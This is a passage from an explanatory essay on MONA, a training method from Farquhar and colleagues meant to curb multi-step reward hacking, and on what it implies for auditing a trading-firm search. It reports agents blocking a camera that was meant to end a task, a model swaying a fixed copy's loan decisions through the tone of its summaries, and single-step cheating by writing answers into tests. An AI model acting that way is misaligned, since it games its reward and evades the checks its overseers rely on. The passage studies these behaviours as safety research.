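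- In a simple grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera was meant to end the task after one box. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box, which was profitable if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, and the MONA agent did not.

The language models had only two steps to learn, and the researchers designed all three settings to make cheating possible. In the programming setting, they also told the model to behave like a bad programmer at first, so that training had room to improve it. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence about how much it would help in a complicated business.

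In another version of the loan experiment, the approver let a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then based its approval on the result. The trained model soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the decisions depended on nationality again. MONA therefore needs approval to come from a prediction that doesn't use the outcome. In a generate-and-test search, the outcome is usually the whole basis of the score, so applying MONA would mean replacing the test.

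Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An approver who thought it was a mistake would not have rewarded it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not understand, rather than current ones, for which they think monitoring is a better first response.

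Nobody in these experiments applied MONA to a search over agent compositions, and doing so would be difficult. If the generator proposes all eight of the trading firm's policies at once, the whole composition is a single step, so limiting optimisation to one step changes nothing. The owner would have to introduce the policies one by one and have an approver judge each without seeing the closing cash. Even then, the approver might find early buying, exclusive contracts and price matching sensible separately and approve all three. MONA would remove the pressure towards that combination, but the combination could still arise by accident. To prevent that, the approver would have to consider how each new policy works with those already in place.

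### What MONA implies for the dispute

MONA deliberately has the evaluator, called the approver, model the long-term objective. The approver predicts which actions will help, and the agent learns to choose accordingly. The hidden-planner view is therefore largely true of such a system, because its builders have put the foresight in a component that people can examine. An auditor can ask the approver why it predicts that an exclusive contract will be profitable and what will happen to the rivals.

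However, the approver doesn't need to model the whole objective. In the programming experiment, the first-step reward depended only on whether the tests were valid and correct. In the loan experiment, it depended only on whether the summary mentioned nationality. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the loan reward by mistake, so that it encouraged mentioning nationality, and got much the same results. The short horizon therefore seems to account for nearly all of the results in that setting. A task in which an action's benefit comes only much later would require more from the approver, as the grid experiment suggests. When the researchers made the approval less accurate in that experiment, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well.

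The performance lost under MONA is evidence against the claim that every evaluator already contains this kind of model. If an ordinary evaluator could predict every strategy its search might find, it could approve them in advance, and giving up the measured outcomes would sacrifice little performance. MONA loses strategies that work but that the approver can't predict will work. Another part of the system may still predict this, because some candidates, like AlphaGo, plan ahead. But if the trading firm's evaluator uses only the closing balance, an auditor has to look for such strategies in the firms that the search has kept.
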